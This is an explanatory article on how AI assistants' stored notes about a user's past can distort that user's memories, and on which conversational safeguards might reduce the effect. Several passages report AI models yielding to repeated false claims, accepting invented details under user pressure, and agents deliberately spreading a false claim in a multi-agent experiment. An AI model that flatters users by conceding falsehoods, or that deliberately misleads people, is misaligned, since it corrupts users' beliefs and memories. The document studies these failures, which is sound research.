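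In tests, REMORA's transcription got 5.7% of words wrong in clear recordings of people reading aloud, 12.3% with harder speakers and recording conditions, and 10.6% in the clear recordings with loud noise added. Nearly all the errors were wrong words rather than missing ones. This is a serious problem for a memory aid, because a gap in a transcript is much easier to notice than "Tuesday" in place of "Thursday". Even if REMORA answered faithfully from its record and linked to the transcript, it could still send someone to the clinic on the wrong day.

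In a separate survey of 50 people, 92% had at least slight privacy concerns about such a system, though 64% said they would or might accept an assistant that listened with consent. Other designs record less. *Gaze Archive* (Ren and Lu, 2025) describes smart glasses that save what the wearer is looking at when they double-tap a ring. People found this easier and less obtrusive than the alternatives. Because wearers choose what to save, they also have a better idea of what the record contains.

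### Relying on an AI and learning less

People readily rely on an AI when checking would take effort. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), 917 people answered questions about short online videos, and some could also ask an AI assistant that had access to the videos. The assistant was helpful for two rounds, but in the third it gave one group plausible wrong answers.

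People in that group who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video got only about 20% of the answers right, roughly 30 percentage points less than people who hadn't watched it and had no AI. Among those who had watched it, the gap was only 5 to 9 points. Average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 whether the AI was helpful, misleading or absent. People chose what to watch, so those who watched the relevant part may also have been more careful in general.

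The answers were available in the videos, and nobody took a later memory test, so this experiment measured reliance rather than forgetting. A user asking about a dinner from eight months ago is probably somewhere between the two groups, because they were there but may have forgotten the part they are asking about.

Some of this reliance was reasonable, because trusting the AI saved time and usually worked. When the AI was helpful, people who hadn't watched the relevant part did 27 to 35 points better than those without an AI. The people using the AI had also seen it give good answers for two rounds and had no warning that it would stop.

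Whether remembering less is also sensible depends on what the memory is for. Someone who no longer knows their friends' phone numbers has lost very little as long as their phone works. A student who has a chatbot solve their practice problems has missed the point of practising, even if every answer is right. Autobiographical memory includes both kinds. The user in the Priya example can safely leave the date of the dinner and the name of the restaurant to an assistant, provided it saved them correctly. But they need to remember some of the argument to notice that "a loan" is wrong. Nobody appears to have tested whether people who use an assistant's memory for months remember less about events like this.

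## How could an assistant reshape a life story over years?

Someone who uses the same assistant for years will read its accounts of many events in their life, some of them several times. These accounts could affect how they see their life as a whole, as well as how they remember individual events. No published study seems to have followed users for that long, so the case for such an effect rests on research into life stories and on shorter studies of AI systems.

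### The story people tell about themselves

Psychologists call a person's life story their narrative identity. *Narrative Identity* (McAdams and McLean, 2013) describes it as an evolving story that combines a reconstructed past with an imagined future and gives a life some unity and purpose. The story is selective, so a person may leave out hundreds of pleasant dinners and keep the one that seems to explain why a friendship ended.

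Researchers study these stories by asking people to describe scenes from their lives and then looking for common patterns. One pattern is the redemption sequence, in which something bad leads to something good, as when a father's death brings the rest of the family closer. Another is the contamination sequence, in which something good turns bad, as when a man gets a promotion and then learns that his friend lost a job because of it.

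The evening with Priya could fit either pattern. If the story stops when the user leaves the harbour, a dinner with a friend has turned into a quarrel. If the two made up in May and now talk more openly about money, the quarrel led to something better. An assistant whose notes stop in March can tell only the first version.

People develop their life stories partly by telling them to others, who question and reinterpret them. McAdams and McLean cite experiments in which people told more elaborate personal stories to attentive listeners than to distracted ones. In a 2011 study of romantic partners, people were more likely to keep their interpretation of a shared memory if their partner agreed with it. An assistant always replies and tends to agree, so it might have a similar effect, but nobody appears to have tested whether its agreement affects people as much as a partner's does.

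### Changing the story without a false fact

An assistant can influence a life story just by bringing up some events more than others. If it saved a quarrel with a friend but none of the good evenings, the user will mostly read about the friendship at its worst. The good evenings may also become harder to recall, as happened in the experiments on selective retelling.

Chatbots that imitate the dead show how an assistant might reshape a life story. They respond using what the mourner has told them, so they keep repeating the same material back. One woman told Li and Lan that chatting with an imitation of her grandmother had strengthened memories that used to be vague. Another said she would gradually forget how stern her father had been, because she didn't want him to become like that. These were the women's own impressions, and the researchers didn't test their memories.

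Software that writes autobiographies also has to choose which events to include. The interviewer in StorySage, the system described by Talaei and colleagues, asks deeper questions when the user seems engaged and changes the subject when the user skips a question or answers without enthusiasm. This is considerate, but over many sessions the book may fill mostly with what the user enjoys discussing. Users can suggest topics themselves, which should help if they notice something is missing.

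The words an assistant uses for an event can also affect how the user interprets later ones. If it calls a March argument with Priya a "falling-out," the user may see her slow reply in June as part of the same trouble. The word "smashed" similarly changed people's memories of a car accident, but no experiment seems to have tracked how such a word affects a friendship over time.

The assistant can also suggest what an event reveals about the user. McAdams and McLean use the term "meaning making" for when people treat an event as an example of a trait, a goal or a recurring problem. From "left early", an assistant might conclude that the user avoids conflict. If it saves that conclusion, it may use it to explain later events, such as the user leaving a party because of a headache. This kind of influence is the hardest to check, because the user did leave both times and no record can settle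 whether they avoid conflict.

### When the user's answer becomes evidence

A false detail can become better supported each time the assistant mentions it. Write-back is the storing of a user's reply as new evidence after the assistant has recited a memory to them. With Priya, it could happen like this:

1. In March the user types "argued about money", and the assistant saves "user fell out with Priya over a loan".
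2. In November the assistant mentions the loan. The user doesn't remember the details and replies, "Yes, I suppose that loan was the last straw."
3. The assistant saves "user says the loan ended the friendship".
4. In January the user asks why they no longer see Priya. The assistant says it was because of the loan, and adds, "as you told me in November".

That last statement is true. Anyone who checks the new note against the user's messages will find a mention of a loan, so the grading scale used by Dash and colleagues would probably count the note as well supported, even though it leaves out the user's "I suppose." The two notes also seem to confirm each other, although the second exists only because of the first.

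*When Generated Information Returns* (2026) tested what happens when a language model is given its own text as input. Complete false claims appeared more often, even though the text endorsed them less openly. So even if an assistant's note says only that "the argument may have been about a loan", the loan can still reappear in the next note.

Deleting one bad note may not be enough to correct an assistant's mistake. In an experiment from *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), several AI agents used shared message boards to schedule a meeting, and some of them falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which another agent had accepted this claim and asked that agent again. With the whole conversation available, 58% of the answers were false. Removing the single message that seemed most necessary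 to the error reduced this only to 50%. A method that looked for all the messages supporting the claim and removed them reduced it to 2%. The agents that made the false claim did so deliberately, unlike an assistant with a bad note, but a user who deletes the March note could have a similar problem if the November one remains.

### A simple model of repetition

Suppose that each time an assistant recites a wrong item, the user accepts it with probability *a*, corrects it with probability *c*, or does neither. Suppose also that these probabilities stay the same and that the user's response to each recital doesn't depend on earlier ones. The values below are illustrative because nobody has measured them for an assistant.

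If the user never corrects anything, the chance that they get through *k* recitals without accepting the item is (1 − *a*)^*k*, so the chance that they accept it at some point is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*. With *a* = 0.3 and *k* = 5, this is about 83%.

Now suppose that the user sometimes corrects the assistant, and that the first acceptance or correction settles the matter. The user might accept the item at the first recital, or do nothing then and accept it at the second, and so on. Adding up these chances gives:

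*a* + (1 − *a* − *c*)*a* + (1 − *a* − *c*)²*a* + … = *a*/(*a* + *c*)

With *a* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.2, acceptance comes first 60% of the time.

| *a* | *c* | Chance that acceptance comes first | Average recitals until the matter is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 60% | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% | 3.3 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 60% | 20 |

The first and last rows have the same result because only the ratio of *a* to *c* matters in the long run. A user who rarely reacts to a wrong item is therefore no safer in the long run, though they may stop using the assistant before reaching that result. The second row could describe an assistant that loses half of the user's corrections and keeps repeating the item.

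The model's main weakness is its assumption that the chance of accepting a false item is independent from one recital to the next. If 30% of people accept the item the first time they read it and the other 70% never would, the share who have accepted it is still 30% after five recitals. With *a* = 0.3, the model predicts 30% after one recital but 83% after five.

Real people are probably somewhere in between. In the blind-implantation experiment by Bücken and colleagues, a second false claim raised the share of people who accepted the event from about 18% to 25%. If the second claim had persuaded the remaining people at the same rate as the first, the share would have reached about 33%. But the second claim came only a day later. Over several years, the user's memory of the event fades and the assistant's version becomes more familiar, which would tend to raise *a* and lower *c*.

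### Will the assistant notice the mistake?

Once the user has accepted the loan, they may start repeating it to the assistant. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in *Scientific Reports* that tested how seven language models respond to repeated falsehoods. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation. The models affirmed the falsehoods in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies. The worst, GPT-3.5, agreed with 3 of the 100 statements at first and with 18 by the fiftieth repetition.

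These models are old, and the best of them hardly ever gave in, but newer models can also yield to pressure. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London, in which researchers disputed models' correct answers about the climate. All 15 models they tested abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection.

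A user can also lead a model to accept a falsehood without arguing for it. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology asked models about well-known films and novels, then mentioned invented scenes in passing, with openings such as "For me, I really love the scene where". People reminisce about their own lives in much the same way. In the researchers' account, published by Stuff (2026), models sometimes accepted a scene they had earlier identified as false. Claude resisted best, while Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time, according to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*.

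All three studies used facts that a model could have learned in training. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models did worse on obscure subjects, and one person's dinner is a very obscure subject. An assistant can't tell from general knowledge whether Priya borrowed money. It can only compare the user's new account with the March message, and "money" doesn't contradict "loan".

Most of the models in Rodriguez's study also corrected their errors when the researchers showed them their own false replies in a new conversation, without the earlier pressure. An assistant with a memory may not start fresh, since it can carry the false note into the next conversation.

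### Otto's notebook

The argument so far depends on the assumption that an assistant should describe the past accurately. Some philosophers and memory researchers question whether a record and a person's memory are separate enough to simply check one against the other.

In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers argued that a person's mind can include things outside their body. They imagined two people going to a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

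If "The Extended Mind" is right, secretly changing Otto's notebook is close to changing his mind. An assistant that changes "money" to "loan" would then be doing something more serious than misfiling a document.

A regular user might treat an assistant the way Otto treats his notebook, which he always has with him, consults easily and trusts without hesitation. But Otto wrote the entries himself, after accepting them as true. Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that this earlier acceptance was necessary, but it distinguishes his notebook from an assistant's notes. Assistants save most of their notes without being asked. The user in the Priya example hadn't accepted that the loan happened before the assistant recorded it, so it would be odd to say that they had believed in it since March.

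The philosopher Richard Heersmink applies a similar argument to personal identity in *Distributed Selves* (2017). He argues that people's memories of their lives partly make them who they are, and that those memories can depend on photographs, diaries and digital records as well as the brain. On this view, losing or altering such records can change part of the self, so users have a strong claim to control what an assistant keeps about them. But not every note in the assistant's storage is necessarily part of the user, just as a stranger's handwriting in Otto's notebook wouldn't be part of Otto.

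In *AI and memory*, the media scholar Andrew Hoskins (2024) argues that generative AI presents people with "a past that never existed", made from their data but never experienced by anyone. He worries that people may not notice how little control they have over this past, because being able to chat with it makes it feel friendly. He calls the resulting mixture of human and machine a "third way of memory", and he also sees benefits in it, such as recovering a past that people had lost.

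The Priya reply only partly fits his description, because the user did go to the harbour and argue. The wider claim that technology is transforming memory also lacks strong evidence. Hoskins himself quotes the psychologist Daniel Schacter, who said in a 2021 interview that there was no evidence that frequent social media use fundamentally changes how people experience memory in general, though he could imagine it happening. The interview predates ChatGPT, so it leaves open whether assistants could have this effect.

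### People who change the record on purpose

Some people prefer a record that feels right to one that is accurate. In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) had 12 people in Australia use an AI tool to edit personal photographs that were about one, five and ten years old. One woman remembered a day as unbearably hot, but her picture showed a cloudy sky, so she added sunshine. Another had the tool tidy some birthday balloons that had lost a few letters, because she remembered them as they looked when she first opened the door.

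The researchers call this "felt memory", the past as a person experienced it. Neither woman was trying to deceive anyone, and the tidy balloons may be closer to what the second woman saw when she arrived. All 12 participants said editing brought back details or associations. Most also objected to some edits, and nine considered it unacceptable to change a person's identity, such as their face.

The study can't show how common this preference is, because the researchers asked participants directly whether they wanted to change each picture to match their feelings or memories. Even then, participants declined 39 of the 144 opportunities to edit. Only 10 of their 133 requested changes were mainly meant to bring a picture closer to what they remembered. More were meant to strengthen a mood or make the story clearer to other people.

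Eight participants worried that convincing edits could change their memories. One had swapped hats with a friend on a trip, and she used the tool to replace the friend's hat with her own. She later said she might forget the story of the swap if the edited picture stayed on her phone. When she removed a crowd from another picture, the tool also removed the pier that had helped her recognise the place.

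Other people want a record because they don't trust anyone's feelings about the past. In *Black Mirror?*, Ma, Govers and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,053 social media comments about the Looki L1, a wearable camera that records short clips and uses AI to turn them into daily summaries. Some English-language commenters thought such devices could prove what a partner or friend had said, and one called the camera "anti-gaslighting tech". Many others hoped it could help people with dementia. Commenters also worried about how AI might summarise events and infer people's intentions. Even if a clip is genuine, the AI summary can be wrong about who started an argument, so it would be a poor way to settle one.

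### Comfort, truth and whose story it is

There is some evidence that people benefit from seeing their past in a better light. McAdams and McLean report that people who find something positive in bad experiences tend to have higher well-being, though among young adolescent boys, more meaning making went with lower well-being. The general tendency may exist only because happier people tell happier stories. In one study of psychotherapy, however, patients gave short accounts before each session of how their treatment was going, and these accounts began to show a greater sense of control before the patients' mental health improved. This order suggests that the story may contribute to the recovery, although it can't rule out other causes.

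An assistant could help with this without changing any facts, by asking what the user learned from the quarrel or whether anything good came of it. The user might decide that the quarrel taught them to talk about money sooner, a lesson that would hold whether they had argued about a loan or a restaurant bill.

Comfort and truth are harder to separate for people who talk to imitations of the dead. One woman interviewed by Li and Lan felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dying. When she talked to the imitation, she felt as if her grandmother forgave her, which helped even though she knew it wasn't real.

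Another woman showed an old photograph to a chatbot that imitated her grandmother. It replied that the day had been windy, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the chatbot had made it up without being asked to, and she could no longer check with her grandmother.

These two cases differ in whether the person knew what was invented. The woman who added sunshine to her photograph also knew, at least when she did it. Respecting people's authority over their own stories therefore doesn't entitle an assistant to fill gaps for them, even with something pleasant, because they can't decide whether to keep an invention if they don't know it is one.

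That authority also has limits when a story involves someone else. The user can decide that the evening at the harbour ended a friendship, was a silly argument, or isn't worth remembering. But if the money was for a restaurant bill, Priya has no loan to repay, even if a loan fits the story the user now tells.

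## Which safeguards reduce the effect of suggestion?

The user in the Priya example would be less likely to come to believe in the loan if something made them question it. Psychologists have tested warnings, corrections, error checks, source displays and careful interviewing. Most of their experiments used films of crimes or articles on public affairs, and some of the methods that worked depend on being able to go back to the original event, which is impossible for an evening at the harbour.

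### Warnings after the misinformation

Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 25 papers in which researchers warned people about misinformation they had already read or heard, just before the memory test. Some of these papers allowed a full comparison of how well people remembered the original details:

| | Misled about the detail | Not misled | Gap |
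|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 51.5% correct | 74.7% correct | 23.2 points |
| Warning | 63.3% correct | 71.4% correct | 8.1 points |

A warning therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap. (Blank and Launay report that the effect fell to 43% of its usual size, but that figure compares odds ratios, where "no effect" is 1 rather than 0, so the percentage points are easier to interpret.) Most of the change came from misled people doing better. A little came from the others doing worse, which may be chance, but people who distrust an account may also reject its true details. Psychologists call this the tainted truth effect, and it could lead a warned user to doubt the harbour as well as the loan.

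The warnings differed in how specific they were. The mildest said that an account might contain mistakes, for example because an inexperienced police cadet had written it. Others said that it did contain mistakes, or that none of the correct answers appeared in it. The most specific identified the false detail, as when researchers told people that a woman had not had cereal with her breakfast. The differences in how well these warnings worked were not statistically reliable. More specific warnings ought to work better, and the analysis could easily have missed a real advantage because only two papers used the most specific kind.

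Across five papers, warnings that questioned the source's credibility did not work measurably better than other warnings. In one experiment, for example, researchers pointed out that a description of a car accident was the driver's own account in court. Explaining the deception looked more promising. In three papers, researchers told people before the test that they had planted false details and explained why, and no reliable misinformation effect remained. By a stricter calculation, though, the advantage of these explanations was only borderline.

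Blank and Launay note that outside the laboratory, the person giving a warning seldom knows which details are false. An assistant could give a more specific warning than a police officer if its software records which words came from the user. It could then say that it inferred "loan" from the word "money", even without knowing whether there was a loan.

Timing is a bigger obstacle. These warnings came immediately before the test, but the user might describe the dinner to a friend a week after reading the assistant's reply, without hearing the warning again. According to Higham et al. (2017), warnings given before the misinformation are more dependable, probably because people can catch a false detail as they read it. Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020) reports that advance warnings also reduced errors when witnesses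 gave their account more than once.

### When a warning isn't enough

A warning is less useful when the event is one of several similar ones, such as dinners with the same friend. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (Smołka and Rubínová, 2026), 309 people watched videos of four similar surveillance missions and then received a false account of the first one. Before the test, the researchers told half of them that people's reports "can sometimes include mistakes" and that they should rely on their own memory.

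The warning reduced errors when people chose from a list of answers. It made no clear difference when they described the mission in their own words or answered open-ended questions. Blank and Launay had found a similar pattern, though they thought it might be due to chance. Everyday recall, such as telling a friend about a dinner, is much more like describing the mission than choosing from a list.

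People also found it harder to resist a false detail if it came from another mission they had watched. An assistant makes this kind of mistake if it merges two dinners and says that Priya ordered the mussels at the harbour, when she ordered them somewhere else in January. The user may find this error harder to resist because they remember the mussels.

Warnings also seem to do little to help people notice when someone has misreported their own decisions. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, researchers secretly altered the record of people's choices from a line-up, then asked them to justify those choices. Warning people that procedural errors can occur helped them notice the change sooner, but it did not increase the share who noticed.

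### Telling people that AI makes mistakes

Chatbots often carry a general disclaimer. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT's disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Most of the 1,223 participants in its two experiments read a misleading article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about the economy and their trust in AI-generated information.

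| Added to the article | Trust in AI information | Influence of the article |
|---|---|---|
| Praise of AI beforehand | No clear change | No clear change |
| Disclaimer afterwards | No clear change | No clear change |
| Explanation of AI's errors beforehand (first experiment) | Lower | No clear change |
| Longer explanation beforehand (second experiment) | Lower | Slightly lower, possibly by chance |
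| Correction afterwards | No clear change | Lower |
| Longer explanation and correction | Lower | Lowest, with no clear effect left |

The longer explanation warned readers that AI can invent experts, statistics and studies. The article then cited an invented professor who had supposedly shown a 30% rise in innovation at an invented conference. Readers who had just read this warning trusted AI less, but the article still influenced them.

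The correction told people that some of the arguments were misleading and described criticisms of the theory. The difference between the effects of the correction and the explanation was small enough to be due to chance, so the experiments don't show that corrections work better than explanations. They also measured opinions about economics, which people may hold for other reasons, rather than memories of an event.

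These results conflict less with Blank and Launay's than they seem to. People in the eyewitness experiments had seen the event, so a warning gave them a reason to go back to their own memory. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the readers in their study knew too little economics to see what was wrong, however suspicious they were. After eight months, the user in the Priya example may likewise remember too little to notice a mistake.

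Disclaimers may also be too general to work. Greene and Murphy describe their earlier experiment with invented news about COVID-19, in which posters saying that not all news stories are accurate had no effect on what people remembered or believed. They suggest that a general warning may help only if it refers to the information people are about to read.

### Looking for the errors

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested two safeguards that require more effort. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report about it. Some received a report with errors, which impaired their memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. The safeguards were actively searching the report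 for errors and watching police body-camera footage.

The researchers call the safeguards "largely effective" in the journal abstract but describe the protection as "partial" in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* These descriptions can both be true if the safeguards greatly reduce the effect of suggestion without eliminating it.

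Searching for errors suits a chat better because it needs no recording. But these participants had read the correct version only a day before, and careful reading helps less once memory of the event has faded. Searching every reply for mistakes would also be tiring, and a search for false details may not reveal that a true one, such as an apology, was left out.

There is no footage of the dinner, but the March message or a bank statement could partly take its place.

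### Labels and sources

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a "Made with AI" label with a display showing how many of a text's claims had support, for example "5/5", and which sources supported them. In the study, 81 people rated short texts about silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some of the texts were false, including one about a Chinese dynasty that never existed.

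| What readers saw | False texts | True texts |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| "Made with AI" label | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Display of supported claims | 3.93 | 8.08 |

Without help, readers couldn't tell true from false. The label helped somewhat and the display helped much more.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that labels carry a "transparency penalty": people trust accurate text less once they know an AI wrote it. The best evidence they cite is a 2024 experiment by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, in which an AI label made headlines seem less accurate even if they were true or written by a human. Zhang and colleagues' own results don't show this penalty, since true texts scored higher with the label than without it. They also cite an experiment on health information in which labels had no clear overall effect, so the penalty probably depends on the setting. None of these studies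 tested memory, but the stop-sign experiment by Sim and colleagues did, and an AI label made no clear difference there.

The display succeeded when the researchers chose what it showed, which meant it was always right. An automatic version was much less reliable. When they tested it on 200 AI-written answers, its score would have ranked a correct answer above a fabricated one only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It also took 17 to 26 seconds per answer, which is too slow for a chat.

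An assistant can check claims about a user's past more easily than facts about silk, because it only needs to find the user's own messages. But if write-back has produced a second note about the loan, a display reading "2 sources" would make the assistant's own guess look well supported. To avoid this, the display would have to trace both notes back to the March message.

### Asking before telling

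An assistant can also avoid making the suggestion in the first place. Police interviewers have the same problem, and in the 1980s the psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed the cognitive interview to help with it. Its main elements are:

1. **Context reinstatement.** The witness thinks back to the setting, including the layout, the weather, who was nearby and how they felt.
2. **Free recall.** They tell the whole story in their own words, without interruption.
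3. **Open questions.** The interviewer asks for more about things the witness has mentioned, without suggesting answers.
4. **Permission not to know.** The interviewer tells them not to guess and that "I don't know" is a perfectly good answer.

*The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010) reviewed 65 experiments from 25 years of research. People recalled many more correct details in a cognitive interview than in an ordinary one, and made slightly more errors. The extra errors are unsurprising because people who say more have more chances to be wrong.

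The cognitive interview may be especially useful for older people. Wylie, Patihis and colleagues (2014), in *Misinformation Effect in Older versus Younger Adults*, found that misleading information affected older adults more than younger ones, and that the difference grew with age. They recommend the cognitive interview and questions about where a memory came from. Such questions also reduced errors in the experiment with the cluttered office.

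Context reinstatement resembles the guided imagery that researchers have used to plant false memories, but a witness in a cognitive interview pictures a place they remember before anyone has suggested what happened there. If an assistant mentions the loan and then asks the user to picture the scene, it is following the implantation procedure. It is probably also better for the user to supply the setting. Dando, Dando and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Witnesses and Victims to Invoke Episodic Retrieval Mode*, found that witnesses recalled more when they described or sketched the context themselves than when the interviewer provided the cues.

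Recalling an event first is an unreliable safeguard, because it can make people more susceptible to misinformation they encounter afterward. In 2009 the psychologists Jason Chan, Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich found that people who took a memory test before they encountered misinformation were more likely to report it later. In later experiments, a warning soon after the misinformation reduced this effect, but a warning a day later did not. An assistant that asks for the user's account and then gives a false one could therefore do more harm than if it hadn't asked.

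Still, asking first leaves a useful written record in the chat of what the user remembered before the suggestion. If the user types that they remember shouting but not what it was about, they can look back later and see that they hadn't mentioned the loan.

### A chatbot with a witness protocol

Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, tested a chatbot that follows some of this advice. Twenty-eight people watched a 36-second security video of an apparent robbery, waited 15 minutes and then wrote a witness statement with help from GPT-4. Thirteen used the default version, and the other 15 used one with instructions based on an official guide to interviewing eyewitnesses. If someone mentioned a vehicle, for instance, this version was supposed to ask what colour it was, not whether it was red.

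An hour later, the groups averaged nearly the same score on 50 factual questions, 24.23 with the default version and 24.20 with the guided one. With so few participants, the true difference could have been about three points in either direction.

The groups differed more in how well people judged their own memories. In the guided group, people who felt they understood the event more clearly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match). The default group showed no reliable link between clarity and score, but people in it who felt they understood the event more clearly were more inclined to think GPT's output was accurate. They may have taken their agreement with the chatbot as a sign that both were right.

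This evidence is promising but weak. The researchers looked at several correlations in two very small groups, and some will look important by chance. They also had no group that wrote statements without AI, so the experiment can't show whether either version was better or worse than using no AI.

### "Good, you identified the suspect"

Interviewers can also distort memory after a witness has answered. In an experiment Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield published in 1998, people watched a video of a crime and tried to pick the culprit from a line-up that didn't include him, so every choice was wrong. The experimenter then told some of them, "Good, you identified the suspect." These people later remembered being more certain when they chose, having a better view and paying closer attention. Other researchers have repeated the finding many times, and Florida Tech summarises a review of 23 studies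 with about 7,000 participants.

In *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, Wells, Olson and Charman tested 253 mistaken witnesses and found that confirming their choice two days later distorted their reports about as much as confirming it immediately.

Before hearing the feedback, some people in an earlier experiment spent three minutes privately considering how confident they were and how good their view had been. This largely removed the feedback's effect, presumably because they could then remember their original opinion instead of working it out from the praise.

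When an assistant confirms a user's guess, the user may later remember having been sure of it all along. If the user says how confident they are before the assistant answers, they can later check the chat for any doubts they had.

### How the safeguards compare

The order below is a judgement that combines the evidence with how easily an assistant could use each safeguard in a normal conversation.

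| Safeguard | Evidence | Fit with everyday conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Asking openly before describing the event | Strong for recalling more; mixed for resisting later suggestions | Good, since it needs no record of the event |
| Not confirming a user's guess | Strong, but mainly about confidence in line-up choices | Good, since the assistant only has to hold back |
| Identifying the doubtful detail | Strong for warnings just before a test | Good if the assistant knows which words are its own |
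| Showing the user's original message | Indirect, from footage and an idealised display | Good if the message still exists |
| Searching the account for errors | One experiment, with a one-day delay | Fair; tiring, and weaker once memories fade |
| Explaining why AI makes mistakes | Two experiments; lowers trust more clearly than influence | Fair, as background information |
| General disclaimer or AI label | Several experiments, mostly finding little benefit | Very easy, which may be why it is so common |

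The first safeguard may annoy users, because someone who asks an assistant what happened at a dinner usually wants to be told, not questioned. They won't mind if the assistant simply gives them the name of the restaurant. The extra question is easier to justify when they ask why they fell out with a friend.

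## How should an assistant word what it recalls?

An assistant has to decide whether to mention a memory before it decides how to word it. If the user in the Priya example asks where to eat on Saturday, they may not want to hear about the quarrel, even if the note is accurate.

### When to bring up the past

In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) present Reconsider, a set of instructions that guides a language model through this decision. They developed it from interviews with users of AI companions, chatbots for company or role-play. Six early interviews led them to focus on memory. In eight more, they asked about times when a companion had remembered or forgotten something, or brought it up unprompted.

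Many of the complaints were about memories that were accurate but out of place. One person was happily singing karaoke when the companion, recalling their low mood two days earlier, asked if they were okay. Another wanted an iced drink, and the companion reminded them not to have anything cold. But people also disliked having to repeat things they had already explained.

Reconsider has the model run through five checks for each stored item, in this order:

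1. Validity: whose information is it, how old is it, and is it still true?
2. Permission: would the user allow this use now? If they have asked the companion not to mention something, hinting at it isn't allowed either.
3. Added value: would the reply be worse without it?
4. Present justification: is there a reason to use it at this moment?
5. Scope: does the memory support what the model wants to conclude from it? One bad night is not enough to infer a personality.

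An item that fails on validity or permission isn't used, no matter how useful it would be. For each remaining item, the model chooses whether to ignore it, let it shape the reply silently, mention it, or ask first. A request for permission shouldn't reveal the memory. "Is it all right if I bring up something from the spring?" is better than "Can we talk about your fight with Priya?"

An assistant is least likely to change a user's memory when it uses what it recalls without mentioning it, because the user reads nothing about the past. But this also hides mistakes. If the assistant avoids every restaurant at the harbour because of a quarrel that ended in May, the user has no reason to correct it.

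REMORA, the voice assistant for people with memory difficulties, follows stricter conditions for speaking unasked. Jawaid and colleagues designed it to stay silent unless the conversation suggests a clear question and a stored record could answer it. It also stays silent if the reminder would repeat what somebody just said, or reveal aloud something another person told the user.

### Does Reconsider improve replies?

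Guo and colleagues wrote 80 short scenarios, each with a new message and some background about the user. Five models answered every scenario twice, once with Reconsider and once with brief rules such as not inventing history. Two other AI models, GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, compared the 400 pairs of replies without knowing which was which. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred Reconsider, minus the percentage in which it preferred the brief rules.

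| Model that wrote the replies | Judge: GPT-6 Pro | Judge: Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +41.2 | +35.0 |
| Gemini | +21.2 | +38.8 |
| Grok | +17.5 | +17.5 |
| Claude | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| GPT | −6.2 | +17.5 |
| All five | +15.3 | +22.8 |

Both judges clearly favoured Reconsider for DeepSeek and Gemini. The results for Claude and GPT could be due to chance or to the judges' tastes. The judges agreed on the winner in only 148 of the 400 pairs, and Reconsider won 104 of those.

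Reconsider also includes general advice on conversation, so Guo and colleagues tested a version without the parts about memory. With DeepSeek, the full version beat the shortened one by only about 10 points according to one judge and 9 according to the other, so most of DeepSeek's large gain probably came from the general advice. The researchers also based the scenarios and the instructions on the same interviews, which may have favored Reconsider. They plan to have experienced users rate the replies, but no human has done so yet, and nobody has measured what users remember afterwards.

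In one scenario, a user wants to celebrate finishing an exam that had kept them awake for two weeks. With the brief rules, DeepSeek suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the fear of failing, which brought both up again. Both judges preferred the Reconsider reply, which mentioned only "recent tension". An assistant that told the user to forget about the loan would make the same mistake of bringing it up.

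### Natural reminders and sources

The people Guo and colleagues interviewed liked reminders that simply carried on from an earlier conversation. One praised the question "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?" For this reason, Reconsider has the model mention a memory without announcing that it remembers.

However, that question has the same form as the one about the stop sign. It takes the batch for granted and asks about something else. This is harmless if the user did make the jasmine batch. If they only planned to, the question gives them a false detail where people tend not to doubt it. Adding "according to your message of 3 May" would help them check but would spoil what they liked about the question.

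A reasonable compromise is to use the natural form only for recent things the user has stated, since someone who never made the jasmine will still know that a week later. For an older event, the assistant should give the date and source, and it should label an inference as an inference.

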